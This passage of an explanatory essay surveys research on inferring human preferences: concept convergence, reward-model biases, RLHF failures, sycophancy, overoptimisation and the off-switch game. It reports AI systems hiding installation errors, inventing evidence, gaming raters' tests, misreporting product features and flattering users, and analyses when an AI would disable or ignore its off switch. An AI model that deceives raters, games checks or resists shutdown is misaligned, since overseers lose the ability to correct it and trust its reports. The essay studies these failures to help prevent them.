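- *Mediation* means that for anyone who knows the concept's value, one observation gives no further information about the other.
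- *Redundancy* means that either observation alone is enough to work out the concept's value.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. A thermometer in either half of the tank gives the temperature, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the movements of molecules in one half by observing those in the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if a concept meets both conditions, any other mind that fully explains the link between the observations has enough information to work out the concept. No weaker condition guarantees this. They also show that the result holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met.

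We can try this on two chips from the collector's stone. Testing either chip reveals the mineral, and, ignoring impurities, someone who already knows the mineral learns nothing about the second chip's chemistry by testing the first. So the mineral is close to a natural latent. "Jade" satisfies redundancy but not mediation, because someone who knows only that the stone is jade can still learn from the first chip which mineral the second is. The AI can therefore work out "jade" from the mineral, while the collector can't work out the mineral from "jade" alone. This is encouraging because an AI with a better theory needn't lose the older concept, but the AI still can't tell from this whether she wants both minerals.

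Wentworth and Lorell argue that concepts converge in practice. They point out that babies learn a word from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it. Researchers also find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and can graft parts of one network onto another.

But the theorem requires the two minds to make the same predictions about the observations, and across a large capability gap they often won't. Natural latents also don't always exist. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, says the work has too few concrete examples and is vague about how the mathematics applies to them. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis itself and makes much the same argument as an earlier post, which held that natural abstractions depend on the observer. Babies and their parents have similar bodies and brains, and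 today's networks learn from the same human photographs and text, so their agreement is weaker evidence about a mind that learned from something else.

### What comparisons of models and people have found

A network's *representation* of something is the pattern of activity inside the network when it responds to that thing. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even when some learn from images and others from text.

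*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that part of the apparent agreement came from how researchers measured it, because larger networks can score as more similar by chance. According to the summary of these results in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), correcting for this removed most of the trend in overall similarity, but larger models still agreed more about which things are neighbours. For example, two models might both place a lion next to a tiger, but at different distances. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models were more alike before training (0.86 on a common measure) than after it (0.61), so much of their similarity comes from their shared design.

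Agreement between models would help AI infer human preferences only if the models also agreed with people. Some evidence suggests that they do. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) found that higher-performing vision and language models generally matched recordings of brain activity better. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), five models and 20 people rated 766 words on ten dimensions. GPT-4 and three other models resembled people more than the older GPT-3.5 did, though model size explained only about 16% of the variation in similarity.

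Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models which of two objects, such as a lion, a banjo or a car, was more like a third. They used 35,000 answers from each model to map its concepts, then compared the map with one built from 4.7 million human judgements. Larger models tended to have more human-like maps (r = 0.45), but size made no significant difference after controlling for other model features. Training to follow instructions mattered most. GPT-5.4, tested for comparison, had a less human-like map than some open models with much lower scores on standard benchmarks.

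Better performance has even been associated with less brain-like processing. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) compared 43 image classifiers with recordings from the visual areas of two monkeys' brains. For each picture, the study calculated how strongly the activity favoured one category over another, such as a boat over a car. These values had a correlation of 0.57 between the two monkeys, but an average of 0.29 between the classifiers and the monkeys. The more accurate a classifier was on a standard test, the less it resembled the monkeys (r = −0.70). Training on more data didn't increase the resemblance. Two monkeys are a small sample, and these classifiers are far simpler than current AI systems, but the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that better performance always makes processing more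 brain-like.

Concepts such as justice matter more to people's preferences than concepts such as boats and cars. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list whatever came to mind for abstract words. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and measured how well each model matched people across the words. The models relied more on word associations than people did and mentioned feelings and other inner states less. The best model had a correlation of 0.38 with people, compared with an estimated correlation of about 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. A second experiment, with different words and participants, gave nearly the same result.

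The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them directly how strongly each word related to qualities such as emotion, morality and touch. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models did better. So the models could report most of what people associate with these words but didn't produce it unprompted as people do. An AI like this might correctly answer that moving house would make someone lonely, yet leave loneliness out when it plans the move. Soares's imaginary learner has a more extreme version of this fault, since it asks about wind patterns long before it asks whether happy-looking people need brains.

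### Love and freedom

A model's existing concepts can also affect what it learns from people's ratings. A *reward model* learns from human choices between answers to score an AI's answers. Developers usually build it from an existing language model, the *base model*. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each reward model gave to every word in its vocabulary.

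One developer trained two of these models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom". Across 27 positive wordings of the question, the Llama-based models ranked words about personal achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively higher, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed on 27 negative wordings, such as "the worst thing ever". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the base models, before any preference training.

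They then trained their own reward models from small versions of Gemma and Llama, using the same data and settings for both. The difference narrowed as they added data, and roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it. But models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that much training. The difference also remained large in a pair that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, using a method that preserves more of the base model.

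This is a practical case of the identifiability problem. The ratings left some questions about people's values open, and the answers to those came from the base model. More ratings can help, but only on the questions they cover. Christian and colleagues' results show that two systems can learn from the same people and reach different conclusions about what those people value. Neither model's values were necessarily inhuman, since plenty of people would choose love over freedom or the reverse. The researchers tested mostly single-word answers from models that are small by current standards, but when they compared the base models directly, they found that the difference generally grew with size.

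### How much a small difference matters

Suppose an AI's concept of jade agrees with a collector's for 999 of every 1,000 pieces on the market, but the AI mistakes a green resin for jade, and the resin costs a hundredth as much. If the AI picks one piece from an ordinary shop, it will almost certainly choose real jade. But it will buy resin if it tries to get the most jade for her money. Searching harder makes the error worse because the AI becomes more likely to find things that it wrongly counts as jade.

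In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares apply similar reasoning to the whole future. They expect current methods to produce AIs with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training. The world that best satisfied those drives would be nearly worthless to people, and a superintelligent AI could create it. They think an AI's values have to be almost exactly right, because strong optimisation turns a small difference from human values into a disaster.

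Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts this conclusion for an AI that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can. But Carlsmith thinks developers should instead build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Such an AI needs to reject dangerous actions in the situations it actually meets, and it could do so without sharing people's picture of an ideal future, using concepts quite unlike ours. Similarly, image classifiers can be reliable enough for practical use even though they make mistakes on specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

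Carlsmith also doubts that an AI's drives will be so strange. Evolution couldn't aim people directly at spreading their genes, because early humans had no such concept. Language models acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, so developers can aim training at those concepts. Developers have already had some success in getting good behaviour to carry over to new situations.

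The classifier comparison is weaker for an AI that searches for options, since the search can produce its own misleading cases, as it did with the resin. Carlsmith's proposal partly avoids this by having the AI check whether each action breaks a rule, instead of looking for the highest-scoring outcome. But a rule such as "don't deceive anyone" also relies on a concept, and an AI pursuing a forbidden result may find a route that its version of the rule doesn't cover. Carlsmith acknowledges this risk and agrees that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations. A later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, adds that people will have to extend their concepts to a world that AI has changed greatly, and will probably want AI's help doing so.

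The reply is most convincing for preference inference when the AI acts on a modest scale and the person can inspect the result. The collector, for example, will notice the resin when the first parcel arrives. Carlsmith calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange drives to keep an AI that is smarter than people from seeking power over them, and he wants to move away from any such arrangement quickly.

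## Learning from ratings that people can only partly judge

Developers learn much of what people want from AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of an AI's answers. Raters often can't easily check these answers. They may have three minutes to judge an argument about a story they haven't read, or ten minutes to judge a program.

### How RLHF works

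Developers start with a language model that already writes fluently and usually train it on good example answers. They then have it write two or more answers to the same prompt and ask a rater which is best. This is useful because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. Researchers have also taught agents to play video games by asking people to pick the better of two short clips of their play.

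Next, developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices, though it may also keep its base model's leanings, such as those towards "love" or "freedom". The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(y) is the score of answer y. The formula is Boltzmann rationality with two options and a β of 1. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices raters made. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

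Finally, developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They include a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which discourages strange text that happens to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this training as

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(t · r(y))

where π₀(y) is how often the starting model gives answer y, and t is how hard the training pushes for a high score. Developers can get a similar effect without this last step by having the model write N answers and keeping the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N.

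Human ratings are now only one of several sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that users like, and that follow the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. For some tasks, a program can check the answer by running tests on code or verifying a proof.

An AI can also do the rating. In Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers according to written principles, and its choices train the reward model. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which training on AI feedback worked about as well as training on human feedback. An AI rater may notice errors that a person would miss, but people still have to write the principles and judge whether the AI applied them as intended.

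### A slight preference for the wrong answer

Suppose a model can give two answers to a question about mixing medicines, one correct and plain, the other wrong and polished. A rater who could check them would value the correct answer at 1 and the wrong one at 0, and by the Bradley-Terry formula would pick the correct one about 73% of the time. The actual rater can't check, and values the correct answer at 0.6 and the wrong one at 0.9. With that difference of 0.3, the wrong answer wins about 57% of comparisons.

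More labels don't help, because they make the reward model more accurate about how the answers look to raters, not about which answer is correct. With 100 comparisons, the model's estimate of the difference will typically be off by about 0.2, so it could still score the correct answer higher by luck. With 10,000, the typical error is about 0.02, and the model will almost certainly score the wrong answer higher.

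Training can then turn this slight preference into a strong one. Suppose the starting model gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. By the formula for the trained model, this rises to 25% when t is 1, 53% when t is 5, and 83% when t is 10.

A larger capability gap makes it harder for raters to tell which answer is right, and a more capable model can make a wrong answer more convincing. But it may also give fewer wrong answers to begin with. If the starting model gives the wrong answer only 0.1% of the time, a t of 10 raises this to just 2%. Shapira and colleagues show more generally that the effect almost disappears when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. This is more reassuring for settled facts than for questions on which the model is uncertain.

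### Raters who see only part of what happened

An AI agent may run hundreds of commands and show its user a short log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF teaches an AI when raters see only part of what it did. Their rater forms a belief about what probably happened and chooses accordingly:

P(o beats o′) = σ(β · (V(o) − V(o′)))

Here o is what the rater sees, and V(o) is the average value of what might have happened, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each possibility is. Standard RLHF treats the ratings as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the AI to make its work look as good as possible, which is the right goal only if appearances are accurate.

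In one example, an agent has to install graphics software. If the installation fails, an error appears in the log unless the agent added a short command that hides it. A rater who sees no message doesn't know whether the agent hid an error or never attempted the installation.

Suppose, for illustration, that not trying is worth 0, a visible failure −2 and a hidden failure −5, because the user may later rely on software that isn't there. A rater who thinks silence has probability p of meaning a hidden failure values silence at −5p. When p is below 0.4, this is better than −2, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors even though hidden failures are the worst outcome.

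Raters can also be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can turn on a long log that the user would rather not read. If raters doubt that no message means success, the agent learns to produce the log, but it can learn to skip the installation if they assume success too readily.

Lang and colleagues call the two failures *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. In deceptive inflation, the AI makes its work look better by causing raters to overestimate it more. In overjustification, raters underestimate the work less, but what the AI did to impress them makes the work itself worse. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to plan what to do next. They prove that if RLHF favours a worse policy over the truly best one, the favoured policy must show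 at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

Lang and colleagues tested whether developers could correct for what raters don't see. In four small simulations, they gave the learning program exactly what the rater would believe after each observation. Standard RLHF produced the wrong policy in all four. The corrected version produced the right one in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the program couldn't infer from the ratings how much the rater valued each case separately.

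The correction also requires an accurate model of the rater's beliefs. Small mistakes in that model do little harm if the ratings, interpreted with a correct model, would determine what the rater wants. Otherwise, even small mistakes could do significant harm. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the rater knew the AI's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its effects. People can't meet either condition when the AI is much more capable than they are.

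### Higher approval without better answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained this way mislead real people. In one task, a small language model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students who could program judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

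| Task and source of reward | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' tests. In one case, its program passed all of the rater's tests but only 27% of the full test set. The untrained model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

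The reading results are much weaker evidence than they first seemed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so training could only teach the model to sound right.

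Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the two reading set-ups and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the study with human raters. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation. That is a fair defence of using a reward model that hasn't seen the story. But a capable AI would normally know more than its raters, and here the AI lacked the story too. The programming results are more reliable, though the code also cut off about a third of the task descriptions.

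Liang and colleagues tested a situation closer to a capability gap. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers and gave only the chatbots a full table of each product's features. During training, a larger language model played the shopper and rated the advice straight away. Satisfaction rose steadily, while the real value of the purchases fell until shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the televisions had one, when neither did.

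The researchers then had real people use chatbots trained this way, in a study with 200 participants. People rated the advice 3.74 out of 5 on average. After those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirements, the average fell to 2.65, and 64% of buyers chose to return the item. The chatbot had the right answer and could have given it, so missing information can't explain this result.

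*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, but several kinds of misleading language became more common, including *paltering*, the use of true statements to give a false impression. On political questions, the increases ranged from about 4% to 10%.

### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to endorse what the user believes, even when the belief is false or unwise. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it within days.

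The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

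Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

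Their theory also explains how a few obvious errors can protect against this. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices exactly, the average score depends on the average *log-odds*, the logarithm of an answer's ratio of wins to losses. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 60% of the time in nine equally common pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, where its mistake is glaring. The average log-odds is then slightly negative, so the reward model favours correction overall. This protection disappears if a more capable model learns to avoid glaring mistakes but still makes subtle ones.

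Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, as they do with thumbs-up ratings, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief will tend to see a correction as an error. They did not compare these raters with people rating answers to someone else's questions, so this is still a conjecture.

Newer models also often agree with users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. Without special instructions, it agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on contested questions about language research. When a simulated user kept disputing its answers to factual questions, its accuracy was 60%. Telling it to put accuracy ahead of agreement raised its accuracy to 82%.

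Naveed and Fain then had 398 people each use one of the versions to discuss public policy or improve an email. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the version with no special instructions. Yet in an international survey the researchers cite, people mentioned truthfulness more often than anything else they wanted from AI. A reward based on satisfaction would have favoured a less accurate assistant, even though the quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

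However, people don't seem to want unlimited agreement. Neither of Naveed and Fain's two deliberately sycophantic versions got significantly better ratings than the ordinary one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that users considered an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They also sent their experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

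The paper's main result comes from an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for what the user was already inclined to do than against it, but chatting with it brought the choices of people with opposite inclinations closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts, 82% had predicted that chatting would push those choices further apart. Chatting also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer.

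Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the facts the chatbot mentions. This suggests that sycophantic advice can still help people with familiar decisions. But people can allow for a bias only if they know roughly how large it is, and they may not know this when the AI knows far more about the subject than they do.

### How much optimisation is too much

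When an AI is trained to score well on a reward model, the true quality of its answers can rise with the score at first, then fall while the score keeps rising. This is called *overoptimisation*.

Suppose half of a model's answers to the question about medicines are obviously bad and score 0. Another 49% are correct and plain and score 0.6, and 1% are wrong but polished and score 0.9. Best-of-N then has the following effect.

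| Answers written (N) | Average score of the chosen answer | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 49% |
| 6 | 0.61 | 93% |
| 64 | 0.74 | 53% |
| 500 | 0.90 | 1% |

A search over six answers nearly always avoids the obviously bad ones and rarely comes across a polished wrong one. A search over 500 almost always finds a polished wrong answer and selects it, even though the reward model is the same and ranks most pairs of answers correctly.

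In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured curves of this shape. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised answers for the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, it closely followed

true score = d · (a − b · d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the starting model's usual ones, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, for example, the score peaks at d = 5, and the whole gain is gone by d = 10. Larger reward models and more data made the fall less severe.

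That experiment treated the large model's judgement as correct by definition, so it measured only the harm from copying the raters imperfectly. When raters misjudge the answers, even a perfect copy of their judgement can lead to the same fall. Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers gave higher and higher ratings as their purchases got worse. Shapira and colleagues also show that even if answers that correct the user score higher on average, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can make training favour agreement once it pushes strongly enough toward high scores.

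Developers can stop training early or increase the penalty for moving away from the starting model. But to know when true quality peaks, they need a measure of it other than the score, and they may not have one for tasks that people can't judge. A more capable system can also search further for high-scoring answers, so it may pass the peak sooner.

### One reward for many people

The raters discussed so far all wanted the same thing but failed to recognise it. Raters also disagree because they want different things, and a standard reward model combines their preferences into a single score. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats.

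By the Bradley-Terry formula, direct answers then score about 0.4 higher. The gap would be the same if every rater were nearly indifferent and picked the direct answer 60% of the time. The reward model can't distinguish a divided population from a uniform one with a mild preference, so training treats both the same. If the starting model gives each kind of answer equally often, then with t = 10, 98% of the trained model's answers are direct, and the 40% who want caveats get them 2% of the time.

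Gârbacea argues that AI should learn what each person prefers. An expert and a beginner need different explanations, and someone whose preferences on length, tone and detail are all in the minority gets an answer that is wrong for them on all three. Most raters are also English-speaking, Western and educated, so averaging their choices doesn't give the average preference of the model's users. Gârbacea cites a benchmark on which personalised models did 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones. Developers could add a small set of adjustments for each user to a shared model instead of building a separate large model for everyone.

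Personalised reward models face serious objections. A system that knows someone's values and weaknesses can manipulate them more easily, and its records threaten their privacy. It could keep people comfortable with their current opinions, and outsiders would find it harder to check how it treats everybody. A reward model for one person also has far less data to learn from. Gârbacea considers these risks manageable and proposes *bounded personalisation*, in which tone, length and difficulty vary but accuracy and safety rules stay the same.

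This boundary makes sense for preference inference too, because the ratings of someone who can't judge an answer still show whether they found it too long. But it can be hard to apply, because leaving out a caveat can be a matter of style in a recipe and a factual error in advice about medicines. A personal reward model also loses the benefit of averaging many raters, which cancels some of their individual mistakes, though not the ones they share. If Shapira and colleagues are right about people who rate answers to their own questions, such a model would be especially prone to sycophancy. OpenAI says that letting ChatGPT remember things about a user has made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

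### Helping raters judge

An AI can improve the ratings by pointing out flaws in an answer before a person rates it. Two OpenAI studies tested this kind of help. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that people who read AI-written critiques noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that AI critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, and a rater who can't follow the code may not be able to tell which reports are real. People working with AI critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone, with fewer false reports.

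*Debate* gives the rater two opposing advisers. Khan and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read in full. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. The models could quote the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real, so the judges had some facts they could rely on. They may have no comparable facts when the dispute is about what someone would want in an unfamiliar situation.

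*Task decomposition* breaks a problem into parts small enough for a person to check. In a separate 2024 study, some of the researchers behind the misleading-RLHF experiments had an AI divide complicated programs into simpler pieces. With this help, non-experts solved a third more programming problems and did about as well as experts working alone. The method works best when the parts can be checked separately. Checking each step of a long-term plan may not be enough, because the steps can all be reasonable and still lead to an outcome nobody wants.

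Wen and colleagues point out that most research on such help hasn't tested it on errors that a model has learned to make convincing. They tested a different remedy, a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models that had become misleading through RLHF.

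Another remedy is to penalize agreement. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. They didn't test their formula in training, but they cite earlier research in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, so a person or system has to know that the belief is false. Optimizing strongly for reward could also teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses.

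In Liang and colleagues' method, an AI simulates what happens after someone takes a chatbot's advice, and the rater judges the advice after seeing the result. The simulation can be imperfect as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the person, because then the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

In the study with real shoppers, people rated the chatbot trained this way 3.69 before they knew the outcome and 3.71 afterwards. Among its users who bought something, 23% returned their purchase, compared with 64% for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. This is the clearest success among these remedies because it improved both what people got and how they felt about the advice. But anyone can tell whether a television has the resolution they asked for. If an AI recommended a treatment that slightly changed people's personalities, raters might understand the simulated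 result no better than the advice itself.

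## Choosing whether to act, ask or hold back

An AI will usually have to act before it is sure what someone wants, however much it has learned from what they do, say and approve of. A host who is 90% sure that a guest wants more chips can refill the bowl, ask, or wait and watch. The best choice depends on how bad a mistake would be, how much trouble a question would cause, and how much the host can trust the answer.

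### Assistance games

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley described this situation as a game with two players, a person and an AI, who share one reward function that only the person knows. Researchers now call it an *assistance game*. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the quantity that both players try to maximise as

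J = E[ Σₜ γ^(t−1) · R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ) ]

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, hₜ is what the person does, and aₜ is what the AI does. θ stands for everything the person wants, and γ is again the discount. The AI starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the observer only watches, but in an assistance game the AI acts while it is still learning, so it can weigh the value of asking a question against the value of continuing the task. The person also has a reason to be informative. Someone building a house might mark out the foundations first, because a helper who sees the outline can start digging. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the AI should conclude from a person's action depends on their whole policy, including what they would have done if they had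 wanted something else.

Laidlaw and colleagues see this as an advantage over RLHF, which rewards single replies and so discourages a model from asking what the user meant. An AI in an assistance game also gains nothing by fooling the person, since its score depends on what the person wants rather than how pleased they say they are.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used a very small assistance game to work out when an AI would let people stop it. The AI is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to press the off switch. If the AI is off, both players score 0.

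Suppose the AI thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the AI would do better to switch itself off. But a person who judges perfectly will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A person who judges wrongly 20% of the time allows 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones. Deferring to them is worth

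0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

That's still better than 0 or −2. The AI has no rule about obedience, but it lets the person decide because their decision contains information that the AI lacks. The same AI might well protect itself against a lightning strike that would cut its power, since the strike contains no such information.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the AI is. If the person makes mistakes, the answer depends on how uncertain the AI is. When its belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring is

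Δ = σ² · S − |μ| · C

C is the probability that the person overrules what the AI would otherwise have done. S measures how much more willing the person becomes to allow the action as its value rises. When the AI is nearly certain, σ² is close to zero, so even a small chance that the person will wrongly overrule it can make deferring worse than deciding for itself. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

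*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends this to several other models of human error, including one in which people can't rank some of their options. When people are fallible in any of these ways, the AI leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain what they want.

### How a wider gap weakens the reason to defer

The car is sure what to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving. A wide capability gap could put adults in the toddler's position. In the table, the action is still worth either +10 or −20, but the AI becomes increasingly confident that the action is good.

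| AI's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Value of deferring to a judge who errs 20% of the time | Error rate above which the AI stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2% |

When the AI is 95% confident, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring to the fallible judge is worth 7.4, so it acts. At 99% confidence, it defers only to someone who is wrong less than 2% of the time. A more capable AI will tend to be more confident in its conclusions, and people will probably judge its plans less accurately as the plans become harder to follow. Both changes give it more reason to act without deferring to them.

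If an AI's confidence is justified, people benefit on average when it ignores their attempts to stop it, because most of the actions they would have stopped were good ones. But people can't easily tell whether an AI is right to ignore them.

The off-switch paper assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. Under its formula, someone who wrongly stops an action worth +10 one time in five would wrongly allow an action worth −20 only about 6% of the time. That's plausible when people can see what is at stake, but Conitzer's ants couldn't have judged an antifungal any better just because the colony's survival depended on it.

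Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that making an AI uncertain enough to defer reduces its performance more when it has more actions to choose from, and a more capable AI will usually have more. In their game, the AI can learn only from the person's decision, but they note that an AI with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide. Yudkowsky's related worry, which he calls the problem of *fully updated deference*, is that an AI that has learned all it can from people will get no new information from their objections.

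### An AI that is confidently wrong

These calculations treat the AI's probabilities as correct. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of only 60%, but a programming error makes the AI assign 99%. It acts, and people lose 2 on average when they could have gained 3.2.

Objecting may not help much. If someone who errs 20% of the time tells this AI to stop, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence only from 99% to 96%. A second independent objection lowers it to 86%, and the action looks worse than doing nothing only after a third. People who share a misunderstanding don't object independently, so the AI might count a crowd's objections as one. If it gives the person's true reward function a probability of zero, no number of objections will raise that probability.

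Ryan Carey made this case against assistance games in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). In Carey's examples, a programmer's mistake in the reward functions that the AI considers removes its reason to obey a shutdown command, and people would most need the off switch after such a mistake.

In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli, Anca Dragan and colleagues proved that when people sometimes give mistaken orders, a robot that works out what they want can do better than one that follows every order. But the advantage can disappear if the robot's model of the person leaves out something they care about. Suppose a travel agent program knows about price and journey time but not that its user is afraid of small planes. It will treat the user's refusals of cheap, fast flights as mistakes and may eventually book one anyway. Including things the user doesn't care about does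 much less harm, because the robot can learn to ignore them.

One response is therefore to have the AI consider a wide range of possible wishes. Milli and colleagues also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and records what it would have done otherwise. A robot with a sound model of the person's preferences should mostly agree with its early orders, so frequent disagreement suggests the model is wrong. This test works best for things the person can judge. If the AI is far more capable than the person, people should expect frequent disagreement even when its model is sound.

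Carey prefers a shutdown mechanism that relies on one small, carefully checked part of the system and would work even if everything the AI believed about people were wrong. A more capable AI might also notice that it keeps failing to predict people's objections and conclude that its model of people is wrong, but only if it was uncertain about that model to begin with.

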